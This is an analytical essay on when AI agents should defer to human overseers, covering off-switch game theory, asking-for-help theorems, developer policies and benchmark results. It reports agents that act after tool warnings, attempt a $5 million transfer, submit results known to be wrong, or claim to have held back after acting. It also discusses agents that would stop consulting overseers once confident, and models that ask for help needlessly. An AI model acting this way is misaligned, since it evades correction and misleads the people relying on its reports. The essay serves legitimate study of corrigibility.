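In the hotel example, Harriet knows everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the human rational and the robot's objective correct, but gives each of them only some of the facts. Russell is a co-author.

In their main example, a person asks an assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows whether the deletion code is the legacy or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs for both of them:

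| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The best policy, worth 1.75, is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code. The assistant therefore sometimes acts alone, even though the person makes no mistakes and both have the same aim.

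Garber and colleagues prove that an AI never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows, and can always defer if the human knows everything the AI knows. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving the human more information can reduce how often the AI should defer. As agents come to read more files and logs than the people who approve their actions, the best policy may therefore be to defer less often.

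If the assistant could tell the person which kind of code it had, the person could make every decision correctly. Asking would then be worth 2, and the assistant would again have a reason to ask. But the person's verdict as verifier would depend partly on the assistant describing the code honestly.

### Deference that does not depend on doubt

The arguments so far apply to agents that defer because they are unsure what people want. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the off-switch result also assumes the AI is already trying to serve the human, which nobody knows how to ensure. It proposes a way to modify any goal so that the agent accepts changes to that goal. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes deference a separate value with strict priority over the task, so that no amount of confidence about the task would outweigh it.

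*The Veto Variable* describes another route, from the philosopher Elliott Thornley, in which an agent with no preference between running for a shorter or a longer time could accept shutdown even if it were certain of its goal. By contrast, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) concludes that an AI that maximises expected utility must represent uncertainty to defer at all.

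The deference that language models learn in training may be closer to a habit or a priority than to the calculation made by Robbie, the robot in the off-switch game. If so, a model need not stop deferring as it grows more confident, and fully updated deference is a weaker objection to trained agents than to Robbie.

MIRI doubts that habits of deference would last. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reproduces parts of the online supplement to MIRI's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training for corrigibility is likely to produce substitutes that look right during training but go wrong as an AI becomes more capable. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes one possible substitute, an agent that consults an overseer only when it thinks the overseer knows more. During training the overseer would usually know more, so this agent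 would look like one that had learned always to defer. It would stop consulting the overseer once it thought it knew more itself.

### What a caught mistake teaches

The training argument applies even to an agent that never stops asking the verifier. If the verifier always stops harmful actions, the model may learn to propose actions and wait for a verdict without learning what makes some of them harmful. The model would then be competent only when paired with the verifier. This is a hypothesis about what training does, and the theorems above neither prove nor refute it.

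A simple calculation shows how deferring could merely move safety into the verifier. Suppose that before proposing to delete a table, a coding agent can check whether any program still reads it. The check takes time worth 5 units and always finds any problem. Without the check, 5% of deletions would destroy records worth 1,000 units.

If the agent trains without a verifier, skipping the check reduces its reward by 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 on average, while checking reduces it by only 5, so training favours checking. If a verifier blocks 95% of harmful deletions and the agent isn't penalised for blocked attempts, skipping the check reduces its reward by only 0.05 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 2.5 on average. This is less than the 5 it loses by checking, so training favours leaving the check to the verifier.

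The agent that skips the check does harm in 0.25% of deletions with the verifier and in 5% if the developer removes it. An agent trained without a verifier would do no harm in either case. In this example, training with the verifier has made the model less safe when it acts alone, even though it still looks fairly safe with the verifier in place.

The result depends on blocked proposals carrying no penalty. A penalty of more than about 53 for each one would make checking worthwhile again. Developers could add such a penalty, but it would teach the agent to avoid whatever the verifier blocks. If the verifier recognises important tables by their names, the agent may learn which names to leave alone without ever checking which programs use those tables. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argues more generally that training against an observed bad behaviour removes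 the behaviour but does not show whether it removed the cause.

A 2016 result by Orseau and Armstrong, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe, also gives reason to doubt the hypothesis. It concerns learning agents that people sometimes interrupt. If the interruptions are not too frequent, agents that use "off-policy" methods, which can learn about one way of behaving while following another, learn the best behaviour for their reward as if nobody had interfered. Blocking an action therefore does not always distort what an agent learns. But if the reward leaves out the harm, the agent would still learn the harmful behaviour.

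Language models learn from a large body of text before anyone trains them as agents. That text contains plenty of warnings about deleting databases, so a model would not need the verifier to teach it why such deletions are harmful. The risk is that the model stops using what it has learned, as the agent in the example stops making a check it can make.

To test the hypothesis, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with a verifier and one without, and then run both without the verifier. If the copy trained with the verifier does more harm, training with the verifier has raised h0.

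## The case for deferring as a stage of learning

People who defend deference as a stage of learning think a new agent can soundly depend on its verifier as long as it learns from the answers it gets and so needs fewer of them. When a verifier blocks a deletion, a coding agent learns only that the verifier rejected it. If the database administrator instead tells the agent what to do with the table, and the agent remembers the answer, it can handle the next table of the same kind by itself.

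The strongest support for deferring as a stage of learning comes from two Berkeley theorems, both co-authored by Russell. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that an agent can learn to avoid disasters almost as well as its adviser while asking for help less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to an agent that also has to do useful work.

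### Asking in unfamiliar states

Most learning algorithms with a mathematical guarantee try every option and keep what works, which is fine if the agent can recover from any mistake. Plaut and colleagues study mistakes it cannot recover from. They call these catastrophes, and the term covers fairly small ones, such as crashing a robotic vehicle. In their example, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. If nothing distinguishes the two in advance, no algorithm can guarantee a good result. The agent needs outside information, which in the theorems comes from a mentor, a trusted adviser it can ask what to do in a given state.

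At each of T steps, the agent sees a state and chooses an action, which has some probability of avoiding catastrophe. The product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe through all T steps. The agent never observes the probabilities, so it learns only from the mentor's answers. In the 2024 paper, the agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe through all T steps minus the agent's. If the mentor would succeed with probability 99% and the agent with probability 96%, the regret is 3 percentage points.

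To use an answer more than once, the agent has to carry it over to similar states. Let m(s) be the mentor's action in state s, and let μ(s, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a there. Plaut and colleagues assume that for any two states s and s′,

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′),

where L is a constant. They call this local generalization. It means that borrowing the mentor's answer from a nearby state adds only a little risk, and that the possible added risk grows with the distance.

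The agent keeps a list of the unfamiliar states it has asked about, with the mentor's answers. It also runs an ordinary learning algorithm that predicts what the mentor would do. At each step it makes a prediction and finds the nearest state on the list where the mentor's answer matched that prediction. If that state is further than a threshold ε from the current one, the agent asks the mentor, does what the mentor says, and adds the current state and the answer to the list. Otherwise it acts on its prediction.

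The agent also asks at random in familiar states to keep training its predictor. In the 2025 algorithm, it still takes the action it had already predicted, so the answer affects only later predictions. The agent therefore defers only in unfamiliar states.

This rule partly answers the objection that a confident agent, like Robbie, stops asking. Even if the agent in the theorems is completely sure of its prediction, it asks the mentor unless the mentor has already given that answer in a similar state.

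### An example with old tables

Suppose that only one thing matters about a database table: how many days ago a program last read it. Every table then has a place on a line from 0 to 800. The administrator keeps tables read within the last 400 days and deletes the rest. Keeping a table is always safe. Deleting one read today is certain to destroy records the company needs, and the risk falls linearly to zero at 400 days. L is therefore 1/400, or 0.25 percentage points of risk per day. Let the threshold ε be 50 days.

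| Days since last read | Agent's prediction | Nearest state on the list with that answer | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | Delete | None | Agent asks, mentor says delete |
| 720 | Delete | 20 days away | Agent deletes |
| 100 | Delete | 600 days away | Agent asks, mentor says keep |
| 130 | Keep | 30 days away | Agent keeps |
| 420 | Delete | 280 days away | Agent asks, mentor says delete |
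| 380 | Delete | 40 days away | Agent deletes |

The last deletion is a mistake, since the administrator would have kept that table. Local generalization limits the added risk to 40 × 0.25% = 10%, and in this example it is 5%. The worst mistake the rule allows, with a risk of 12.5%, is deleting a table at 350 days because the administrator said "delete" at 400. The agent cannot delete a table that a program read last week, because the administrator has never said "delete" for a table read anywhere near that recently.

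The number of questions is also limited. Whenever the agent asks in an unfamiliar state and its prediction is right, the new answer lies more than 50 days from every earlier answer of the same kind. Only eight such answers fit among the tables to keep and eight among those to delete. Not counting the random questions, the agent therefore asks at most 16 times, plus once for each wrong prediction in an unfamiliar state, even if it sorts a million tables.

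### What it means to ask more and more rarely

A 12.5% risk of losing needed records is too high, and even small risks add up over a long job, so the agent needs a stricter threshold when T is larger. On a line of length 1, the 2025 algorithm sets ε to 1/√T. The table below shows how the guaranteed limits change with T when L is 1. It omits the real bounds' constants and logarithms, and including them would make the numbers larger.

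| Steps | Mistakes | Added risk per mistake | Total added risk | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 1% | 10% | 1,000 (10% of steps) |
| 100,000,000 | 100 | 0.01% | 1% | 1,000,000 (1% of steps) |

The agent makes ten times as many mistakes on the longer job, but each carries a hundredth of the risk, so the total risk falls. It asks a million questions instead of a thousand, but they make up 1% of its steps instead of 10%. Plaut and colleagues describe this as becoming self-sufficient, although the agent never completely stops asking.

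In the 2025 paper, regret is the reward the agent loses compared with a mentor who starts in the same place. If a catastrophe happens early, the agent can lose the reward from nearly all T steps. On a line, the added chance of catastrophe shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/4), so the expected loss grows no faster than about T × T^(−1/4) = T^(3/4). The total loss can keep growing, but the average loss per step approaches zero because T^(3/4) grows more slowly than T.

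Plaut and colleagues judge the agent strictly, by comparing it with a mentor who avoided ruin. Some earlier work judged an agent only against what it could still achieve from its current state. By that standard, an agent that had already ruined everything would count as successful, since no action could help any more.

Unlike a line, real situations have many dimensions. With n dimensions, both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). If a table's state had ten relevant features instead of one, the guaranteed limit on questions would still be about 43% of steps after 100 million steps, and would fall to 10% only after 10²² steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds grow only slightly slower than linearly when n is large, and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest giving the agent existing data at the start,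 so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space with questions. A language model's training text gives it such a start.

### What the guarantee assumes

Local generalization is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove in the 2024 paper that, in the worst case, any agent whose questions become rare is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would. They divide a line into short sections, each with its own safe action, so an answer in one section doesn't help in the others. Suppose the line has length 1 and L is 1, with 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions. The agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrong on about 450,000 steps. Each wrong guess has on average a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing catastrophe, so the agent avoids catastrophe with a probability of about 0.001%.

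The theorems therefore require the mentor's policy to belong to a known set of policies that is simple enough to learn. "Keep below some number of days, delete above it" is simple enough, as long as the states arrive with some randomness and nobody can pick exactly the tables the agent will get wrong. If the administrator's real policy lies outside the set, the agent may keep making wrong predictions, and the theorems no longer limit how many.

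The agent must also see everything relevant about its state and measure distances between states exactly. It must recognise when a situation is new, though it doesn't need to know L. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector for unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build. If the agent's measure of similarity leaves out which program uses a table, the tax table looks like its neighbours, and the limit on the harm from each mistake no longer applies. Robbie made this kind of error when it treated a holiday that Harriet paid for as another business trip.

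The guarantee is only relative to the mentor, who may be imperfect. If the administrator deletes every table that has gone unread for 300 days, the agent learns to do the same, and each autumn it deletes tables that a program reads every January. Its regret is still close to zero. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes uses need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one it may be better not to use the agent. They also describe a 2019 result by Kosoy, which applies only to a finite number of states, in which the agent can eventually do better than its mentor as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

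Occasional slips are a different problem, because the theorems assume that the mentor always gives the same answer in the same state. If the administrator once says "delete" by mistake about a table at 200 days, the answer goes on the list. The agent can then delete any table between 150 and 250 days without asking, whenever its predictor agrees. The theorems do not limit the damage from such a mistake.

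If the mentor leaves early, a different part of the guarantee is lost. Suppose the administrator leaves after the six tables in the example, when the list has answers at 100, 420 and 700 days. The next table is at 250 days, so the rule is to ask, but nobody is there to answer. The theorems don't cover what happens from then on. Keeping the table would be safe here, but in general the agent does not know which action is safe. Plaut and colleagues note that a mentor may not always be available and leave cautious learning without one to future work.

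Old answers can also stop applying. Suppose the company moves its tax program to a two-year cycle, so it now needs tables that nobody has read for 700 days. The agent has an old "delete" answer for a table unread for exactly that long, so it deletes the tax table without asking. The 2024 theorem allows the risks to change from step to step, but it compares the agent with a mentor whose answers never change, so it does not guarantee that the agent will adapt when an administrator's answers change.

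A developer could make old answers expire by including the date in the state, so that last year's tables are far from this year's. The agent would then ask again as time passed. But the limit on the number of questions grows with the spread of the states the agent visits, and the date keeps increasing that spread, so the theorems would no longer guarantee that questions become rare.

Neither theorem specifies how much regret is worth accepting to avoid a question. Plaut and colleagues treat regret and the number of questions as separate goals because it is unclear how to trade one against the other. But a developer who trains a model to reason about the downsides of asking has to make that trade.

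### Anthropic's constitution

Developers also describe deference as suited to the present period, but for a different reason. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to generally prioritise not undermining appropriate human oversight over its other values. Anthropic's reason is that training is still imperfect, so a model could have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without knowing it, and people need to be able to notice and correct them. The company says it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases.

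In the theorems, the agent learns about its work and stops asking when, by its own measure, the work is familiar enough. Under the constitution, people also have to learn about the agent, and they decide when it may act more freely. A model with excellent judgement would still have to wait until people had evidence of that judgement. This avoids relying on the model's opinion that it is ready, but it requires people to have good ways of checking.

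Under the constitution, Claude may object through legitimate channels and refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not use deception or sabotage to get its way. Anthropic also wants Claude to prioritise oversight even when it is confident in its own judgement, in an attempt to avoid the problem of fully updated deference.

Under the constitution, Claude should withdraw its help and become passive if it has strong evidence that its usual chain of authority has been compromised, for example because someone has stolen the model's weights. Even then, it should not deceive people, copy itself elsewhere, resist shutdown or choose a new overseer for itself.

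The constitution has different guidance for the ordinary case of a person who is slow to reply. On long tasks, it encourages Claude to look for ways to ask a question and keep working in the meantime, or to make choices that people can reverse later. It also calls for special caution before destructive actions, when a pause is most likely to be worthwhile. An agent following this guidance could sort the other tables while it waited for an answer about the tax table.

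### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the core of the Spec as a "chain of command", a framework for deciding which instructions apply. OpenAI revised the Spec on October 29, 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

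According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a new principle on deference in OpenAI's Model Spec requires GPT to remain open to correction because its judgement can be wrong even when it is confident. GPT must cooperate when authorised people monitor, modify, replace or stop it, and it must not hide relevant information or evade monitoring. The principle has the highest level of authority, so no instruction in a conversation can override it. The previous version of the Model Spec, from August, already said that models should not aim to escape shutdown, but it had no separate section on supporting oversight.

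Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, writes that under the revised Spec GPT should flag any evidence of compromised oversight. 日本時事新聞 adds that GPT should raise concerns through legitimate channels where these exist. The Japanese account mentions no fallback for when there are no such channels, so Anthropic's instruction to become passive is clearer on this point.

The Spec's deference is less obviously a stage of learning. In Mowshowitz's reading, OpenAI expects AI to outperform people but still wants it to let them make a mistake after warning them. On this reading, better judgement would improve the model's advice but would not give it the right to decide. Mowshowitz also contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character.

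The guidance on everyday tasks is closer to the theorems. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports an example in which an agent pays familiar bills automatically but asks first when something important has changed, in this case the bank details.

The Spec also covers carrying answers over from one case to another. A deployed language model's weights usually stay fixed until the developer trains it again, so the administrator's answer helps later only if the model has it in the conversation or in a stored memory. According to 日本時事新聞, GPT should carry over earlier preferences and corrections so that users need not repeat them. But it should not treat a request made in one context as a lasting preference unless the user says so, and it should consider whether a memory is out of date, as KIberblick reports. These rules address the danger of outdated answers,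 but the model must still judge which answers are outdated.

In one example from the Spec, a user who had asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a chocolate cake. GPT should ask whether this is a deliberate exception, rather than ignore the earlier request or flatly refuse the order. More generally, the Spec warns GPT not to treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. The agent in the theorems does act on predictions of its mentor's answers, but only near a case where the mentor has given the same answer.

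Both documents describe what the companies want, and training may not achieve it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

### What this view predicts

If deferring is a stage of learning, an agent should ask fewer questions as it gains experience with a kind of task, and h0, its harm rate without the verifier, should also fall. An agent that has asked about tables all along the line should do less harm without the verifier than one that has asked about only three tables. People who think deferring adds safety expect h0 not to rise, but they need not expect it to fall. If deferring only moves safety into the verifier, more training with the verifier should leave h0 unchanged or raise it.

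The improvement should also depend on how familiar the task is. After the administrator leaves, an experienced agent should do well on tables like those it has asked about and much worse on new kinds. A single average harm rate could hide this difference, so a test should measure familiar and unfamiliar tasks separately and remove the verifier at several points in training. Experiments that gradually remove a shield, a program that blocks a learning agent's unsafe actions, test part of this prediction.

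The kind of answer the verifier gives should matter too. An administrator who says what to do with each table gives the agent answers it can reuse, while a program that only blocks bad deletions gives it much less to reuse. Two agents with equally reliable verifiers could therefore have quite different values of h0.

Overconfidence can also make an agent ask less, so a further test would be to move the agent to an unfamiliar database. An agent that had learned when to ask should start asking again, while an overconfident one would probably keep deleting tables without asking.

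## Whether models ask at the right moments

All three views of deference require a model that asks when it is likely to be wrong. A coding agent that is wrongly sure it can delete the tax table will do so without asking, however good the administrator's judgement is. One that asks about all forty tables wastes the administrator's time. An agent can also ask a reasonable number of questions but miss the important one, such as asking how to format its report when it needs to know who reads the tax table. Evaluations therefore need to measure how often a model asks separately from what it asks about.

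Most of the experiments test models as their developers released them, so they measure existing behaviour. That behaviour may reflect some earlier training in asking, since Anthropic, for example, trains Claude to ask. Only a few experiments train a model to ask or escalate and compare it with the same model without that training. Those few are the direct evidence on the effects of training models to defer.

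### Each model has its own threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, whose formula for the escalation threshold appeared earlier, tested eight models on recorded human decisions. The models predicted whether hotel guests would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. They then chose whether to act on each prediction or escalate to a person. The prompt included outside evidence of how likely a prediction was to be correct, such as a statement that 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700 had their loans approved. By comparing cases with different evidence, the researchers could estimate how accurate a prediction had to be before each model would act on it.

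The table gives the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. The last column shows how much worse than an escalation an error would have to be for that accuracy to be the best threshold, calculated by applying the threshold formula in reverse.

| Model | Threshold | Implied cost of an error, in escalations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
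| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means that, on a straight line fitted to the data, the model would escalate most decisions even if the signal indicated perfect accuracy. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the prompt did not specify how serious an error would be. But a developer who replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and kept the same instructions would get an agent that escalates far less often. Neither model size nor model family predicted the threshold.

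Telling a model how much worse an error is than an escalation helps it decide when to escalate, if it can also reason at length. If an error is four times as bad, the model should escalate when its answer has less than a 75% chance of being right. Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 62% of the time without being told this ratio, 64% when the prompt stated it, and 79% when it could also reason at length. The two changes together raised GPT-5-mini's rate from 65% to 87%.

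Models also have default thresholds for abstaining. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B could decline to answer but was not told how confident it should be before answering. It tended to abstain only when its confidence fell below about 39%. That threshold would be best if a wrong answer were only 1.6 times as bad as no answer.

### Confidence that does not match success

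A sensible threshold helps little if the model misjudges its own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's estimate of its accuracy by removing the accuracy signal, recording how often the model escalated, and calculating which signalled accuracy would have produced the same rate. The inferred estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%).

A model can estimate its accuracy well on average and still make large errors in both directions. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its own accuracy was 80%, close to the real figure of 78%. But it underestimated itself by up to 38 percentage points on some loan decisions and overestimated itself by up to 27 on some toxicity judgements. It would therefore tend to escalate loan decisions it could handle and act on toxicity judgements it should escalate.

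Agents can misjudge their chance of success by much more on longer tasks. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate this chance before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% chance of success. If such an agent used the 75% threshold, it would act without asking, and its expected loss would be 0.78 × 4, about three times the loss from asking.

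Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, proves a limit on how much an agent can lose by handing over at the wrong time. The limit depends on how well calibrated the agent's estimate is. He concludes that better calibration matters more than a cleverer rule for deciding when to hand over.

An estimator trained on an agent's past attempts may be a better way to decide when to ask the verifier than the agent's opinion of its own work. Kaddour and colleagues found that agents tended to predict success better before starting than when they reviewed their finished work, although the difference was not always significant. In a small coding test, Shaikh used an estimator trained on labelled past attempts, which became better at telling success from failure as the model wrote more of its answer. The comparison is tentative because the two studies used different tasks.

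The usual training rewards may encourage overconfidence. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning often gives a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. In its tests on school mathematics problems, leading models rarely abstained even when the prompt stated a penalty of 100 points for an error. With that penalty, if abstaining scores 0, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure. Some of the models' confidence may have been justified, since leading models solve nearly all such problems.

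### Asking when it cannot help

Models can also ask for help too often. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on 2,291 multiple-choice questions. A model could answer each question itself or consult an expert. A right answer from either source scored 1 point and a wrong one 0, and the prompt stated the expert's accuracy and the score penalty for consulting.

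When the penalty for waiting was highest, at 1.5 points, consulting the expert always scored lower than answering alone, because a right answer from the expert scored at most −0.5 and even a wrong answer from the model scored 0. All seven models still consulted the expert, at rates from 20.8% to 94.1%.

All the models consulted the expert more often when they were less confident. But the expert's stated accuracy had little effect on how often they did so, and a model that consults a poor expert as readily as a good one has little protection against a bad verifier. When consulting was free, raising the stated accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased the consultation rate by 42 to 72 percentage points, but the actual changes ranged from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 6.

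The wording of the prompt changed how often models asked, in ways that the scoring does not account for. Four of the models asked 12 to 14 percentage points more often with a 0.1-point penalty for waiting than with no penalty. Adding that the expert would reply after 0 seconds, with no points at stake, increased asking in five models, in one case by 23 percentage points. The models could compare two numbers almost perfectly, but when they had to work out from an accuracy and a penalty whether to consult, they chose the better option only 59% to 69% of the time, on a test where always consulting would score 50%.

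The seven models have at most 32 billion parameters, and You and colleagues switched off their extended reasoning, which had helped in the escalation experiment. But the habit also appeared in a wider survey of 46 models, 16 of which asked more than half the time when consulting was certain to lose, even at the lower end of the margin of error.

### Asking about the wrong things

An agent may be unsure because the request is vague or because the task is hard, and a clarifying question resolves only the vagueness. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has agents score these two sources of uncertainty separately and requires them to ask a question when the request is too vague.

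*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents ask the right questions. It uses 300 coding and database tasks, each with several gaps, called blockers, where information has been removed or made unclear. For example, a database task might ask for "quick pit stops" in a motor race without defining "quick". The agent cannot find or guess the answer, but it can call a tool that stands in for a knowledgeable colleague. The tool gives the missing information if the agent asks about a blocker, and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant.

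Recall is the share of blockers that the agent asks about, and precision is the share of its questions that target a blocker. An agent that found four of five blockers by asking fifty questions would have a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%. The agent passes a task if it succeeds in at least one of three attempts.

| Model and task | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
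|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, database | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4, coding | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, coding | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |

In the coding tasks, the two models failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 asked too few questions, averaging 1.8 per task. Claude Opus 4.6 mainly asked the wrong ones. It averaged 4.7 per task, more than the average number of blockers, but three-quarters of its questions were about something else, so it missed about two-thirds of the blockers.

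The fall in pass rates partly reflects a strict test, since the agent must resolve every blocker to pass. If an agent has a 61% chance of finding each of four blockers, it finds all four in 14% of attempts. Over three attempts, it has a 36% chance of finding all four at least once, which is close to Claude's 39% on database tasks. The precision scores may also be harsh, because a sensible question about anything not on the list of blockers counts as irrelevant. The newer GPT-5.5 did better, with a recall of 55% and a pass rate of 32% on coding tasks.

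Agents cannot find most of these gaps by reading the request. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 ask questions but not inspect the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. In the clean-up example, the agent would have to look at the tables to learn that one of them might be for tax.

Models do not always ask when they notice a problem. Trinh and colleagues examined 20 database failures in which Claude had pursued the wrong goal or made something up despite having the tool. In 40% of them, Claude had clear evidence that its result was wrong and submitted it anyway. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found a similar pattern in a task where a model places pieces by following a partner's instructions. GPT-5.5 asked more often when it was less certain which piece was right, but it asked for clarification on fewer than 9% of turns.

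### Stopping before the damage

*AgentAbstain*, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, tests whether an agent can tell when to stop. Each of its 263 pairs consists of a task the agent should carry out and a version of that task with a single change that makes acting wrong, such as a missing detail or a failed tool. The agent passes a pair only if it acts in the first case and refuses or asks for clarification in the second. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero.

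The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs. On average, the models were right on 81% of the tasks where they should act and 59% of those where they should stop. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at stopping (79%) than at acting (77%). Anthropic trains Claude to ask, which may have contributed, but testing this would require running the benchmark on a version of Claude without that training.

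The threshold formula implies that an agent should stop more readily when a mistake would do more damage, but the models did not do this. They stopped correctly on 59% of the tasks that involved changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and on 62% of the tasks that only involved looking up information. In one case, three models tried to transfer $5 million when they should have stopped, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

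In tasks where the problem emerged along the way, the agent had already received a warning from a tool in 74% of the failures and continued anyway. Failure to notice a warning therefore explains only a minority of these errors. In 2.6% of all the runs where it should have stopped, the agent acted and then claimed to have held back, which would mislead anyone who read only its final message.

Models that are better at tasks do not seem to be better at judging when to stop. A model that completed the version of a task where it should act was, if anything, slightly less likely to stop correctly on the paired version where it should stop. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at stopping than their predecessors, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at stopping.

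### What training changes

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the escalation rule. Each example showed how to take the accuracy from the signal, convert it to an error rate, multiply that by the relative cost of an error, and escalate if the result was above 1. The examples covered three of the four kinds of decision. The trained model then made the right choice in 98% to 100% of cases, including every case about film ratings, the kind left out of training.

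When the researchers removed the accuracy signal, the share of right choices on hotel bookings and loans fell from 100% to about 84%. The model's arithmetic was still correct, but it made up the accuracy figure it needed, usually between 75% and 85%.

Suppose the model makes up an 80% chance of being right. If an error is four times as bad as escalating, the expected harm from acting appears to be 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 times that of escalating, so the model acts, whether its real chance of being right is 60% or 95%. An invented figure matters little when an error is fifty times as bad, because escalating is nearly always right. But when an error is only four times as bad, the right choice depends on the model's real accuracy, and the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

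This counts as dependence because the model had learned to use an outside estimate of its reliability without learning to make one. It relied on that estimate to tell it when to ask. When the estimate was missing, the model did not treat that as a reason to escalate, even though a person was still available to take the question. The experiment doesn't show that training made the model worse at deciding when to escalate without the estimate, since the ablation includes no result for the untrained model under that condition. Training on examples with no estimate, where the right answer is to escalate, might remove this failure.

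You et al. found a different weakness after training three small models to consult an expert only when it was worthwhile. Training cut regret, the expected points a model loses by not making the better choice, by 59% to 87%, from at least 0.10 points per question to at most 0.04. But the models became less consistent. Consulting an expert who is right 95% of the time for a 0.25-point deduction is worth the same as consulting one who is right 80% of the time for a 0.10-point deduction, so a model should treat the two offers alike. The share of sets of equivalent offers that a model treated inconsistently rose from 5–10% to 11–31%.

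Part of this rise may be a side effect of improvement, because a model that always asks, whatever the terms, is perfectly consistent. But the trained models were still responding to something other than the value of the help. One of them, SmolLM3-3B, also did worse than before training when waiting costs exceeded the range it had trained on.

Trinh and colleagues used training to improve the questions Qwen3 32B asked. The model received a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a new blocker and −0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, plus a final reward equal to the share of blockers it had found. Recall, precision and pass rates rose on new tasks. Training on database tasks also improved questions on coding tasks, and vice versa. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it could not resolve.

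Another possible explanation for the transfer between domains is that the model learned, in part, that there is always something to ask about. Every task in both domains contained blockers, and the reward favours asking even when a question will probably fail. In a task with four blockers, finding a new one earns 0.3 plus a quarter of the final reward, or 0.55, so a question is worth asking if it has more than about a 15% chance of success. Tasks with nothing missing would distinguish between the two explanations.

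Other methods do train or test on both vague and complete requests. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that its trained agent asked about 86% of vague instructions, and judged correctly whether to ask in 84% of all cases, including those with nothing missing. Methods with similar rates of asking could differ substantially in how often they judged correctly. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that with prompting alone, models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to help. Their training rewards asking only when a query is ambiguous. It also gives a question more reward the more the user's reply raises the probability that a separate, fixed model assigns to the correct answer.

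### Leaving the decision to an outside rule

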